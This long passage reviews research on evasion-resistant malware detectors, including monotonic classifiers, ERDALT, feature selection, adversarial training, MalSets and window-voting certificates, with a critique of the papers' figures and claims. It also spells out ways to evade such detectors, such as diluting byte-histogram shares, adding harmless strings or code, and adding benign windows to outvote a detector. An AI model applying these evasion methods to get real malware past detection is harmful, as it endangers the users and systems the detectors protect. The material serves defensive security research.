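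With the EMBER features, the constraint lowered AUC by only four to five points, presumably because the set of over 2,000 features includes more direct signs of malware. But it also made both classifiers easier to evade. Of the 200 files, 21 more evaded the network and three more evaded the trees, though the increase for the trees may be due to chance.

Part of the explanation could lie in the byte histogram, which EMBER records as shares that add up to 1. Take a linear classifier with a weight $w_i$ for the share $p_i$ of each byte value. For any constant $c$,

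$$\sum_i w_i p_i + b = \sum_i (w_i + c)\,p_i + (b - c)$$

A designer can therefore add the same amount to all 256 weights until none is negative, and subtract it from the bias, without changing any file's score, so banning negative weights doesn't restrict how the model uses the shares. The constraint stops the model from treating flags and counts as evidence that a file is harmless, but the model can still use shares this way, and an attacker can dilute the suspicious byte values by adding others. A monotonic classifier trained on EMBER may rely on these fragile features more heavily than an unconstrained one, which has other evidence to use. Gimenez and colleagues didn't test this.

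They consider the random forest with the 40 features the best compromise, at 94.6% AUC and 98.5% robustness. The measured figures support this choice, since only three of its 200 files evaded detection. With so few files, such a result can barely be distinguished from a perfect one, because a detector that 1% of malware could evade would still score 100% in about one test in seven. The monotonic detectors' advantage is that their robustness is proven, provided the values of the 40 features really cannot decrease. However, the better of the two gives a malicious file a lower score than a harmless one in almost a quarter of all such pairs.

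## Can robust features be learned from examples of attacks?

Choosing the 40 features by hand required an expert who knew the file format and the attackers' tools, and the monotonic detectors that used them ranked files poorly. Gimenez and colleagues therefore tried to learn robust features from recorded attacks. Their detector, ERDALT (Empirically Robust by Design with Adversarial Linear Transformation), starts from a standard feature set such as EMBER and learns which features and combinations of features the attacks failed to lower. The attacks can come from off-the-shelf tools or from malware found in the wild.

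### What a transformation does to the features

A perturbation vector is the difference a transformation $T$ makes to the features of a program $P$:

$$\delta = \varphi(T(P)) - \varphi(P)$$

It has one entry per feature, which is positive if the feature rose, negative if it fell and 0 if it stayed the same.

Suppose a detector counts the calls to CreateFile and to CreateFileEx, and a program has 5 of the former and 2 of the latter. The attacker replaces one CreateFile with a CreateFileEx:

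$$(4, 3) - (5, 2) = (-1, +1)$$

Swapping back changes the counts by (+1, −1). An attacker who can make both swaps can lower either count, so neither is monotonic. Their sum stays at 7 either way.

The same arithmetic shows which other combinations would work. Replacing a call to CreateFile with one to CreateFileEx changes the weighted sum $a \times$ CreateFile $+\; b \times$ CreateFileEx by $b - a$, and the reverse swap changes it by $a - b$. Neither change may be negative, so $a$ must equal $b$. If the attacker can also add useless calls to CreateFile, the perturbation vector (1, 0) changes the sum by $a$, so $a$ cannot be negative either. The only combination left is the total number of calls multiplied by some positive constant.

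Other features can have negative weights. An attacker can presumably only switch the flag "signed by Microsoft" off, so giving it a weight of −1 produces a feature that the attacker can only increase. Incer and colleagues reversed their signer flags by hand, and a learning algorithm could find the same change from examples of attacks.

### One linear layer and three losses

ERDALT is a neural network with two parts. The lower part is a single linear layer that multiplies the original features $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce new features, $L(x) = Wx$. The upper part is a monotonic network that computes the malware score from the new features. The linear layer serves as the post-processing step $g$ in Proposition 2.

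Most network layers also add a bias and apply an activation function. ERDALT's linear layer does neither, so a given perturbation vector has the same effect on the new features in every program:

$$L(x + \delta) - L(x) = L(\delta)$$

Training can therefore test a transformation by feeding its perturbation vector through the layer as if it were a file. If no output is negative, the transformation cannot lower any of the new features.

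The training procedure minimises three losses, which are numbers that measure different kinds of error:

- $\ell_1$ is the usual detection error on labelled files.
- $\ell_2$ penalises negative outputs of the linear layer when its input is a perturbation vector.
- $\ell_3$ pushes $W$ towards a diagonal table, in which each new feature depends on only one original feature.

The third loss penalizes merging features. A perfectly diagonal layer can keep a feature, reverse its sign or drop it, but it can't add the counts of CreateFile and CreateFileEx. Gimenez and colleagues don't explain why they included this loss. It may keep the layer from learning complicated combinations of features that fit only the recorded attacks. This is a real risk because they had 1,033 recorded attacks and EMBER has 2,351 features, so there are at least 1,318 independent weighted sums of features that none of the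 recorded attacks changes. Many of these sums could be unchanged only by coincidence.

### Proposition 3

Let $\Delta_M$ be the set of perturbation vectors that single transformations in the threat model $M$ can produce on any program. Gimenez and colleagues state in Proposition 3 that ERDALT is robust if $\Delta_M$ is finite and known during training. The proof also needs the linear layer to meet its constraint exactly, with $L(\delta) \ge 0$ for every $\delta$ in $\Delta_M$.

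Suppose the attacker turns $P$ into $P'$ with $n$ transformations, and $\delta_j$ is the change in the features at step $j$. The changes add up to the total difference:

$$\varphi(P') - \varphi(P) = \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_n$$

Each $\delta_j$ belongs to $\Delta_M$, because the set covers every program, including half-altered ones. The layer is linear, so

$$L(\varphi(P')) - L(\varphi(P)) = L(\delta_1) + L(\delta_2) + \dots + L(\delta_n) \ge 0$$

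The changes don't lower any of the new features, so the monotonic upper part still flags any program it flagged before. In the CreateFile example, three swaps leave the total unchanged and two added calls raise it by 1 each, which takes it from 7 to 9.

It matters that the set is finite because training has to check the vectors one by one. Adding 60 copies of a call doesn't enlarge the set, since each copy adds the same vector.

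### Where the conditions fail

Training balances the penalty $\ell_2$ against detection errors, so the finished layer may still give slightly negative outputs for some perturbation vectors. These small violations add up when an attacker repeats a transformation. One that lowers a new feature by 0.01 lowers it by 10 after 1,000 repetitions. A designer can at least check for violations by multiplying the finished table of weights by every recorded vector.

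The records may also not show individual steps. An adversarial example often combines several transformations. If one of them lowers a new feature by 1 and another raises it by 3, the recorded change is +2 and the layer passes the test. The attacker can then leave out the step that raised the feature.

The finite-set condition fails for any feature that is a share or an average, because the change then depends on the program. Take two programs whose strings contain 1,000 characters each. The attacker adds the same 1,000 characters to both, 300 of them the letter *e*:

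| | Share of *e* before | Share of *e* after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with 200 *e*s | 20% | 25% | +5 points |
| Program with 500 *e*s | 50% | 40% | −10 points |

One transformation produces changes of different sizes and even opposite signs, and no finite list covers the changes across all possible programs. EMBER's byte histograms and much of its string data consist of shares of a total, so Proposition 3 doesn't apply to ERDALT as Gimenez and colleagues trained it.

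Combining the shares into a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of byte value $i$, doesn't solve the problem. If byte value 1 has a larger weight than byte value 2, an attacker can lower the sum for a file full of 1s by adding 2s. The sum is safe against every addition only if all the weights are equal, but then it is the same for every file, because the shares add up to 1. A weighted sum of byte shares therefore can't be both useful and monotonic unless the layer offsets the drop in the sum with another feature that rises, such as file size.

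Gimenez and colleagues describe ERDALT as successfully turning fragile byte and string features into robust ones by combining them. The combinations may well be robust against the recorded attacks, but an attacker who adds different bytes could still lower the values of these combinations.

The paper doesn't claim a certificate for ERDALT. It calls ERDALT "only empirically robust" because it depends on its training examples, and says it should converge to a robust classifier given enough of them. That isn't assured when some features are proportions, because no number of examples can cover every possible attack.

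### Keeping only what no attack lowered

A simpler method uses the same perturbation vectors without a linear layer. It checks each feature separately and keeps those that no recorded attack lowered. Gimenez and colleagues call this perturbation-vectors-based feature selection. If the attacker really can't lower the selected features, a monotonic classifier that uses them is robust by Proposition 1.

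Selection is cruder than ERDALT. If the recorded attacks sometimes replaced CreateFile with CreateFileEx and sometimes did the reverse, selection would discard both counts, while ERDALT could keep their sum. In the experiment, selection kept almost none of the byte and string features, whereas ERDALT kept 85% of one group and 94% of the other. For most kinds of feature, ERDALT kept nearly everything that selection kept, and more. The exception was exports, the functions a file offers to other programs. Selection kept all the export features and ERDALT kept about half, probably because the rest didn't help it tell malware from harmless files.

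### Adversarial training as a rival

Both methods compete with adversarial training, which uses examples of attacks to change the classifier and leaves the features alone. Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, distinguish two versions. The full version solves a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x' \in N(x)} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'), y)\right]$$

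Here $N(x)$ is the set of allowed changes to the file's features $x$, $y$ is the correct label, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\theta$ is the classifier's weights. In every round, the inner part searches for the allowed change that most fools the current classifier, and the outer part adjusts the weights to resist it. The search can miss changes that would work, so the resulting classifier isn't guaranteed to be robust. The simpler version, adversarial retraining, adds a set of evasive examples to the training data.

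Generating the attack examples can be the slowest part of training. According to Bostani and colleagues, realistic attacks on Android apps take more than 200 seconds per example. Working out beforehand how each change to an app affects its features cuts this to about one second, but one pass through the training data can still take around 15 hours.

### What 1,033 examples achieved

Gimenez and colleagues gave every method the same 1,033 adversarial examples, which suggests that their adversarial training was the simpler version. They used the EMBER features and the same test as before, with eight attacks on 200 detected files:

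| Defence | Classifier | AUC without defence | AUC with defence | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature selection | Random forest | 96.2% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Feature selection | Boosted trees | 97.5% | 93.8% | 100% |
| Feature selection | Monotonic boosted trees | 92.7% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | Random forest | 96.2% | 97.6% | about 95% |
| Adversarial training | Boosted trees | 97.5% | 97.6% | about 95% |
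| Adversarial training | Monotonic boosted trees | 92.7% | 92.7% | about 95% |
| ERDALT | Neural network | 91.6% | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT and adversarial training | Neural network | 91.6% | 85.5% | 100% |

The simplest method, a random forest trained on the selected features, withstood every attack and lost one point of AUC. It also beat the random forest trained on the 40 hand-picked features, which had an AUC of 94.6% and a robustness of 98.5%. Automatic selection helped the monotonic trees even more, as their AUC was only 76.2% with the hand-picked features.

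Adversarial training did not reduce AUC, but roughly one file in 20 still evaded detection. With the selected features, the random forest ranked a harmless file above a malicious one in 4.8% of pairs, compared with 2.4% after adversarial training. The choice between adversarial training and feature selection depends on how a vendor weighs evasion against ranking errors. Gimenez and colleagues don't report detection rates at a low false positive rate, which a vendor would need to know.

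ERDALT ranks in the middle. Its 96.0% means 8 of the 200 files evaded it, which is too close to the result for adversarial training to call either one better. Combining the two methods stopped the remaining evasions but lowered AUC by 7.5 points. Gimenez and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods work differently. But the combined detector is no more robust than the random forest with selected features, and it ranks files much worse.

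Part of ERDALT's disadvantage may come from the type of classifier, since even the undefended neural network had a lower AUC than the random forest. There are no results for a neural network with feature selection or with adversarial training alone, so we can't tell from the table whether the linear layer is better than feature selection for the same network.

The random forest on the hand-picked features had higher AUC and robustness than ERDALT. The figures therefore don't support the claim in Help Net Security's *New framework aims to outsmart malware evasion tricks* (2025) that ERDALT outperformed both adversarial training and manual feature selection.

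### Taking ERDALT apart

In an ablation study, researchers remove parts of a system to find out what each contributes. Gimenez and colleagues trained the network with and without the linear layer and the monotonicity constraint:

| Linear layer | Monotonic | AUC | Robustness | Files that evaded detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 91.6% | 82.0% | 36 of 200 |
| No | Yes | 87.4% | 71.5% | 57 of 200 |
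| Yes | No | 94.3% | 91.0% | 18 of 200 |
| Yes | Yes | 93.0% | 96.0% | 8 of 200 |

The monotonicity constraint made the network harder to evade when it included the linear layer, but easier to evade when it didn't. This fits the theory, because the linear layer is meant to supply features whose values attacks can only increase.

It is less obvious why the linear layer also raised AUC. It can't make an unconstrained network more flexible, because the next layer could do the same multiplication, so the gain there must come from how the layer changes training. It may discourage the network from using features that don't carry over to new malware families, which would help because all the families in the test were new. The linear layer does make the monotonic network more flexible. Its weights can be negative, so the network can treat a feature as evidence of harmlessness if the recorded attacks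 never raised it.

The eight files in the last row also show that the experiment did not meet the conditions of Proposition 3. If it had, no file could have evaded detection. Either the attacks produced changes that weren't in the training examples, or the linear layer violated its constraint.

### Robust against which attacks?

The perfect scores for feature selection also need care because two of the three classifiers that achieved them aren't monotonic, so Proposition 1 doesn't cover them even if the selection was flawless. The score they give a file could fall when a feature rises. Suppose the random forest has learned that files with many exports tend to be harmless. Selection kept the export features because no recorded attack lowered them, but an attacker might be able to add exports. Withstanding eight attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, doesn't rule this out.

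The training examples and the test attacks also appear to come from the same toolkit. *Phantomware* (2026) raises this objection to EXE-scanner, a detector trained only on adversarial examples. Its designers tested it with the same attacks that had produced its training data, so it may not work as well against others.

Adversarial training against one realistic attack can leave a detector almost unprotected against another. Bostani and colleagues trained a neural network that uses Drebin features against the code-copying attack of Pierazzi and colleagues. The trained network was 63.6% robust against that attack, but only 0.3% robust against EvadeDroid, another realistic attack, which needs no inside knowledge of the detector. Training against an unrealistic attack that alters feature vectors directly gave broader protection, with robustness of 59.3% against the code-copying attack and 48.4%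 against EvadeDroid.

Robustness also depended on the features. A network trained against EvadeDroid resisted both attacks when it used RAMDA, a smaller and denser set of Android features. Adversarial training hardly changed the neural network's F1 score on unaltered Drebin data, but in the worst case it lowered a linear classifier's from 86.1% to 72.6%. Gimenez and colleagues found no loss in their experiment, but that result may therefore not carry over to other detectors.

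Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, studied a Windows detector that reads files as images and adapts to new malware every month. They tested one attack that rewrites a program's control flow, the order in which its instructions run, and another that makes small changes to the image. Training against the rewriting attack cut its success rate from 13% to between 3% and 5%, but the image attack still succeeded every time. Training against the image attack gave no consistent protection against rewriting. The image attack is less realistic, because the altered image may not correspond to any working program, but the failure to protect against rewriting involves real programs.

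McFadden and colleagues found a similar gap between two attacks that used the same collection of benign code. Detectors trained against the older attack were over five times as vulnerable to Replicant as detectors trained against Replicant. Recorded attacks depend on the attacker's strategy as well as the available transformations, so a new strategy may change features that the old one did not.

These experiments tested adversarial training, so they don't show that ERDALT or feature selection would fail in the same way. Both have an advantage over adversarial training when an attack combines known transformations in new ways, because a feature that can't decrease at any single step can't decrease over any sequence of those steps. This advantage doesn't extend to transformations missing from the records, since none of the three methods has any information about them.

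If all the features are counts, a designer can derive the perturbation vectors from the threat model instead of recording attacks, with one vector for each item the attacker can add and one for each possible swap. After training, the designer can check that the linear layer gives no negative output for any of them. Proposition 3 would then certify the detector against those transformations, but someone would again have to work out what attackers can do.

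## Can a monotonic detector lose less accuracy?

Feature selection and ERDALT change the features a classifier reads in order to limit the loss of accuracy. Herzog and colleagues instead change how the classifier combines its features. Their preprint describes MalSets, a detector that reads the strings Drebin's extractor collects from Android apps. Adding content to an app cannot lower the score MalSets gives it, and on unaltered apps MalSets does about as well as several ordinary detectors.

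### How a sum loses evidence

The first layer of an ordinary network multiplies an app's vector of Drebin features, $x$, by a table of weights $W_1$. Because the vector's entries are all 0 or 1, the multiplication picks out one column $w_s$ for each string $s$ in the app's set of strings $S$ and adds the columns up:

$$W_1 x = \sum_{s \in S} w_s$$

The column $w_s$ is the string's embedding, a list of learned numbers. In DeepDrebin, the neural network of Grosse and colleagues, each list has 200 numbers.

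Suppose a malicious string has the value 0.9 at one position in its list, and ten harmless strings each have −0.1 there. An attacker who adds the ten harmless strings changes the sum from 0.9 to

$$0.9 + 10 \times (-0.1) = -0.1$$

The ReLU activation then replaces −0.1 with 0, so the later layers receive no trace of the malicious string at that position. The maximum of the same eleven numbers is still 0.9.

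To confirm that DeepDrebin works this way, Herzog and colleagues rebuilt a trained copy as a model that embeds each string separately and then adds the embeddings. The rebuilt model gave identical results without retraining. They also found that an attack reduced the share of active positions in the first hidden layer from 28% to 13% among those that tend to raise the malware score, and increased it from 18% to 29% among those that tend to lower the score.

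### Taking the maximum instead

MalSets passes each string through a text encoder $e$ and a small network $\varphi$, which produces 200 numbers, none of them negative. At each of the 200 positions, it then keeps only the largest value from any string in the app:

$$r_j(S) = \max_{s \in S} \varphi_j(e(s))$$

This step is called max-pooling, and adding the values up is called sum-pooling. If an attacker adds a set of strings $A$, the new pooled value is

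$$r_j(S \cup A) = \max\big(r_j(S),\, r_j(A)\big) \ge r_j(S)$$

so none of the 200 values can fall. Many additions have no effect at all. For a typical app, two thirds of the code pieces that Herzog and colleagues tried left every pooled value unchanged.

Max-pooling alone doesn't prevent evasion, because the last part of the model, the head, still has to turn the pooled values into a score. Suppose an app has pooled values of 0.9 and 0.1, and the head subtracts the second from the first, which gives 0.8. An attacker who adds a string with a value of 1.5 at the second position lowers the score to −0.6. MalSets therefore uses a head without negative weights:

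$$f(S) = b + \sum_j w_j\, r_j(S), \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

The layers before the pooling can keep their negative weights because they process each string separately, so adding a string to the app doesn't change the values computed for the strings already there. The network can therefore learn any relationship between a string's text and its 200 values, including that all 200 should be low for a harmless string. It still can't learn that a suspicious string matters less when a particular harmless string accompanies it, because no monotonic detector can represent that rule.

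Constraining only the output layer of an ordinary network is not enough to prevent evasion, because the first layer mixes the strings. When Herzog and colleagues banned negative weights only in DeepDrebin's output layer, its F1 fell from 37.5% to 17.5%, and an attacker who knew the model could still get all the malware it detected past it. Fleshman and colleagues had described this arrangement as sufficient, since the inputs to that layer are never negative. Banning negative weights in every layer stopped the evasion but lowered F1 to 13.1%.

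Sum-pooling also preserves the guarantee. The small network's outputs are never negative, so their sum can't fall when an attacker adds strings. But the sum grows with the number of strings, and many weak signs can add up to the same value as one strong sign. Most apps in the test have between 24 and 636 strings, and one has 36,265. MalSets had an F1 of 36.3% with sum-pooling, about two points lower than with max-pooling.

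### Strings that first appear after training

Drebin's feature vector needs a fixed list of strings. The ordinary detectors in the comparison use the 10,000 strings that were most useful to a linear model in the training year. A string that first appears after training is not on the list, so the detector ignores it.

MalSets has no such list. Its text encoder, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, turns any string into 3,072 numbers, and training adjusts only the layers after it. A web address or component name from 2024 therefore gets an embedding even though the original training data ended in 2021.

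OpenAI released this encoder in January 2024, more than halfway through the test period, so it could reflect information that wasn't available in 2022. Herzog and colleagues checked this by putting three older encoders into the version of the model with an unconstrained head. At their best settings, the older encoders scored between 48.1% and 49.1%, compared with 48.1% for OpenAI's. The highest score came from an encoder that only hashes short runs of characters and has learned nothing about language.

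The next table gives the F1 of several versions on unaltered apps. "Own position" means that each string on a fixed list has its own input, with no text encoder.

| Strings the model reads | Representation | Pooling | Unconstrained head | Head without negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Own position | Maximum | 45.7% | 36.9% |
| 10,000 | Text encoder | Maximum | 42.9% | 35.0% |
| 100,000 | Own position | Maximum | not reported | 40.5% |
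| 100,000 | Text encoder | Maximum | not reported | 38.6% |
| All | Text encoder | Sum | 37.8% | 36.3% |
| All | Text encoder | Maximum | 48.1% | 38.4% (MalSets) |

The best monotonic version in the table uses a fixed list of 100,000 strings instead of the text encoder, and it scored two points higher than MalSets. The text encoder removes the need to choose a list, however, and makes the detector's confidence more informative. To measure this, Herzog and colleagues rank each month's classifications by confidence and compare the ranking with an ideal one that puts all the errors last. On this measure, where 0 is ideal, MalSets scored 6.7 and the version with 100,000 strings scored 8.6, but MalSets with an unconstrained head scored 4.2. The constraint therefore also makes it harder for analysts to find the detector's mistakes by checking its least confident classifications.

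Herzog and colleagues also favour reading every string because fewer harmless apps then contain all the features of a malicious one. They report 32% of malware for the list of 10,000 strings, 14% for 100,000 and 3% for all strings. Their wording is unclear, but these seem to be the shares of malicious apps whose features all occur together in some harmless app. If so, this overlap doesn't explain most of the remaining loss, because F1 hardly changed when the share fell from 14% to 3%.

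### Three years of apps and five attackers

The experiment uses an extended version of the Hypercube dataset, which Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues designed to avoid common biases in Android malware research (*Beyond the TESSERACT*, 2025). It contains 224,965 apps that developers uploaded to Google Play between 2021 and 2024. An app counts as malicious if at least two of VirusTotal's scanners flag it, and roughly one in ten does.

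Herzog and colleagues trained every detector on apps from 2021 and used the first half of 2022 to choose settings. The results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024. Each month, they ran each detector on the new apps, then trained it on the correct labels for 400 of them, usually those with the least certain classifications. This imitates a company whose analysts can examine only a limited number of apps. The certificate applies to each month's model separately, so an app that MalSets flags in March could still pass in April after the model changes.

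The attackers could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious app. They had a collection of 33,280 pieces and differed in what they knew:

- The first attacker added random pieces without knowing which features the detector reads.
- The second also chose at random, but only among pieces that would add a feature the detector reads.
- EvadeDroid kept a randomly chosen piece only if it lowered the detector's score.
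- AdvDroidZero used the detector's responses to guide its search, and could also add entries to the manifest.
- The white-box attacker knew the whole model and always added the piece that lowered the score most. This is the code-copying attack of Pierazzi and colleagues.

The attacks' average success rates against the non-monotonic detectors ranged from 61.3% for AdvDroidZero to 96.4% for the white-box attack. No attack succeeded against a monotonic detector.

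For these attacks, Herzog and colleagues added the features recorded for each piece of code to the app's set of strings, without rebuilding the app. The success rates against ordinary detectors therefore assume that an app with up to 100 foreign pieces of code would still work. The zero success rates against monotonic detectors follow from the proof, so the experiment can reveal a programming error in those detectors but not a piece of code that makes the extractor lose a string. Abusnaina and colleagues' monotonic model for Windows detected less malware when they altered real files, so a test with rebuilt apps would be worthwhile.

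### What the constraint costs each type of detector

The comparison also fills a gap in the work of Incer and colleagues, whose monotonic trees used only half the features of their ordinary ones. Here the monotonic and ordinary trees use the same 10,000 strings, so the difference between them comes from the monotonic constraint. Both are built with LightGBM, a boosted-tree library similar to XGBoost.

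| Type of detector | F1, unconstrained | F1, monotonic | Share of F1 lost | White-box evasion, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model (Drebin) | 30.5% | 23.6% | 23% | 100% |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 38.1% | 23.9% | 37% | 100% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5% | 13.1% | 65% | 100% |
| MalSets | 48.1% | 38.4% | 20% | 96.5% |

MalSets is 14.5 points ahead of the monotonic trees, the next best type of monotonic detector in the table. Some of that lead comes from MalSets using more strings. With 100,000 strings, the monotonic trees reach 28.2%, still at least ten points behind the max-pooled models that use the same list.

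MalSets loses the smallest share of its F1, as Herzog and colleagues emphasise, but this is a weak argument for the design. The linear model loses only slightly more, 23%, and it loses fewer percentage points than MalSets (6.9 compared with 9.7). The sum-pooled version in the earlier table loses only 4% of its F1, because it was much worse to begin with. MalSets does well mainly because the unconstrained model behind it is the best in the comparison, so it still matches ordinary detectors after the constraint lowers its F1.

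Replacing the linear head with a more elaborate one doesn't recover the lost accuracy. Herzog and colleagues tried three alternatives, including a min-max network, which can represent "and" rules that a weighted sum cannot. The three alternatives had F1 scores between 36.4% and 38.5%, no better than the simple linear head.

### Why every detector scores so low

An F1 of 38.4% is low compared with the results above 90% that are common in Android malware research. In a set of 100 malicious and 900 benign apps, for example, a detector with roughly that score could catch 38 malicious apps, miss 62 and raise 62 false alarms. Its false positive rate would then be about 7%, far above what a vendor could accept.

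Detectors other than MalSets also scored low. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) tested ten detectors on the same apps and months, again with 400 new labels a month. Their F1 scores ranged from 26.8% to 43.5%. On three older datasets, the best detectors reached 84.5% to 92.9%.

Chow and colleagues found several reasons why older datasets give higher scores, including the proportion of malware. On apps from 2021 to 2023, five detectors scored between 55% and 61% when 42% of the apps were malicious. They scored between 27% and 46% with the same amount of malware but enough harmless apps to lower its share to 10%.

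Another reason is that some researchers take malware from one app market and harmless apps from another, so a detector can succeed by recognising the market. In one experiment by Chow and colleagues, a neural network trained and tested on such a mixture had an F1 score of 93.6%. When they swapped the two markets in the test data, the score fell to 7.6%.

Many datasets also leave out doubtful cases. One of the older datasets counts an app as malicious only if at least 15 scanners flag it and drops apps with fewer detections, which are often harder to classify. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt that dataset with a minimum of two detections, the network's average F1 fell from 84% to 77%.

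However, these choices can't fully explain the low scores on Hypercube, because MalSets scored 76.9% in the first half of 2022 with the same labelling rule and a similar share of malware. Some of the later drop must come from changes in the apps. Every detector that Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro tested on Hypercube lost between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 a month. The 76.9% score is somewhat inflated, because Herzog and colleagues used the first half of 2022 to choose MalSets's settings.

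In those early months, the unconstrained version scored 79.3%, only 2.4 points higher than the monotonic version. Over the 30 test months, the gap was 9.7 points. A monotonic detector may therefore lose much less when its training data is recent, although the tuning makes this comparison uncertain too.

### When attacked apps enter the training data

Vendors keep retraining their detectors, and attacked apps can end up among those that analysts label. To test the effect, Herzog and colleagues had the white-box attacker alter every malicious app from January 2022 onwards and added the altered apps to the pool for labelling. One attacker stopped as soon as the detector classified an app as benign, while another continued until the detector's confidence was also high enough that the app would not be sent to an analyst.

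| Detector | F1, no attack | F1, attacker stops early | F1, attacker also avoids analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 38.4% | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| MalSets with an unconstrained head | 48.1% | 36.7% | 30.3% |
| DRMD | 43.6% | 32.3% | 34.1% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5% | 17.4% | 17.7% |
| LightGBM | 38.1% | 9.1% | 5.4% |

The white-box attack reduces the unconstrained version's F1 to 2.3% when it is trained without attacked apps. Training on attacked apps restores most of its performance, and only 24.5% of the malware it would otherwise detect then evades it. MalSets beats the version trained on attacked apps by less than two points against the attacker who stops early, but trails it by almost ten points when nobody attacks. A vendor whose analysts regularly see attacked apps therefore gains much less from the certificate than the 96.5% evasion rate suggests.

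Recovery depends on labelling the right apps, however, and an attacker who avoids the analysts lowers the unconstrained version's score by a further six points. It also depends heavily on the detector, as LightGBM hardly recovers at all. McFadden and colleagues found that a detector stays robust and accurate over three years of changing apps only if its training alternates between attacked examples and newly labelled apps. Even then, its resistance to additions that weren't in its training has to be tested, while MalSets needs no examples of attacks.

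### Is the loss affordable?

Herzog and colleagues call this robustness "affordable" in the title of their preprint, which is fair for a vendor that now uses one of the ordinary detectors in the comparison. MalSets scored higher than ten of the twelve existing detectors, all except DRMD and TIF (another neural network). Its lead over the random forest (38.3% F1) and LightGBM (38.1% F1) is smaller than the variation between training runs, so these are ties. Such a vendor could switch to MalSets and gain a certificate against added content without losing F1.

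The answer changes if the vendor is willing to adopt the new design without the monotonicity constraint. Max-pooling and the text encoder raise F1 to 48.1%, and adding the constraint to get the certificate then lowers F1 by a fifth. In the example above, the certificate would cover only the 38 malicious apps that MalSets detects.

These results come from a single dataset with one type of feature. Cavallaro co-authored both the MalSets preprint and the paper that introduced Hypercube, and no other group appears to have repeated the experiment yet. MalSets also suits Android unusually well, because all of Drebin's features take the form of sets. Only some Windows features do, and Herzog and colleagues haven't tested MalSets on them.

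Other researchers could repeat the experiment on public Android data. *McNdroid* (2026) presents a benchmark of apps spanning 12 years, and running the experiment on it would show whether the loss of accuracy grows as apps change. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes ELSA-RAMD, a European research network's benchmark that tests detectors against changes over time and attacks on both feature vectors and real apps. A test on real apps would also check the assumption that added code never removes a string.

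## How do other certificates compare?

MalSets and the other monotonic detectors withstand any amount of added content, but a change that lowers a single feature can void their certificate. Other researchers have built certificates that cover added, deleted or overwritten content, but only up to a stated size.

Most of these certificates use some form of randomized smoothing, in which the detector classifies many altered copies of a file and takes the majority verdict. If a small edit can affect only some of the copies, it cannot overturn a large enough majority. Researchers report the results as certified accuracy, the share of test files that the detector classifies correctly and whose verdict provably stays the same under any edit of the stated size.

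### Cutting the file into windows

One version replaces the random copies with fixed pieces of the file. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cuts each file into equal-sized windows and runs MalConv on each window separately. The file gets the class assigned to the most windows, and a tie counts as malicious.

In a hypothetical example, a 100,000-byte file is cut into 100 windows of 1,000 bytes, and MalConv labels 70 windows malicious and 30 benign. An attacker then overwrites 18,000 consecutive bytes, which can touch up to 19 windows if the edit starts in the middle of one. In the worst case, all 19 change from malicious to benign. That leaves 51 malicious windows and 49 benign ones, so the detector still flags the file.

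In general, an edit of $p$ consecutive bytes touches at most

$$\Delta = \left\lceil \frac{p}{w} \right\rceil + 1$$

windows of $w$ bytes. Each window that flips takes a vote from the malicious side and gives it to the benign side, so the verdict is safe if

$$n_m \ge n_b + 2\Delta$$

where $n_m$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of malicious and benign windows. In the example, 70 is at least 30 + 38. The proof makes no assumption about how MalConv labels a window or how the attacker chooses the bytes, but it does require the edit to be in one place. Changing a single byte in each of 21 malicious windows could leave 49 against 51.

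Saha and colleagues tested several numbers of windows on files collected in 2022, using the first 2 MB of each file. The certified accuracy is for edits that touch at most two windows, and the last column gives the size of edit this allows:

| Detector | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Largest edit covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 98.6% | none | none |
| 4 windows | 98.2% | 12.2% | 512 KB |
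| 8 windows | 97.8% | 40.9% | 256 KB |
| 16 windows | 93.3% | 49.2% | 128 KB |
| 24 windows | 90.2% | 54.0% | about 85 KB |

Certified accuracy rises down the table partly because the edits get smaller. Saha and colleagues write that their detectors certify between 37% and 64% of files against 200 KB edits. That doesn't fit these results, in which no detector certifies more than 54% of files, even against edits that touch only two windows.

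Small files can't get a certificate. Saha and colleagues leave out windows that contain only padding, and a certificate requires a lead of at least four windows. With eight windows, this rules out every file up to 768 KB. Even with 24 windows, the 33,334-byte program from the EMBER dataset would fit into one. Small files probably account for much of the gap between accuracy and certified accuracy.

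The detectors did better against actual attacks. One attack that appends bytes got 82.5% of 200 detected files past MalConv, but only 10% past the detector with four windows and 7% past the one with eight. With 16 or more windows, every attack that used full knowledge of MalConv, including two that rewrite code throughout the file, succeeded at most 5% of the time. However, none of these attacks targeted the vote, and Saha and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the window size could try to alter every window.

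### When the attacker adds windows

Saha and colleagues include insertions in their threat model, but their proof doesn't cover an insertion in the middle of a file. One extra byte near the start shifts every byte after it, so the contents of all later windows change.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by padding the headers and each section with zeros until each fills a whole number of windows. A new section then gets its own windows and leaves those of the other sections unchanged. An insertion inside a section still shifts the rest of that section. The paper extends a 2023 version by three of the same researchers, which covered only overwriting and appending.

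Added windows give the attacker new benign votes but don't remove malicious ones. In the example with 70 malicious and 30 benign windows, 40 added benign windows produce a tie, which counts as malicious, and 41 evade detection. Even if all 100 original windows are malicious, 101 benign ones outvote them. So an attacker who can more than double a file's size can always defeat the vote, provided the detector labels the added windows benign.

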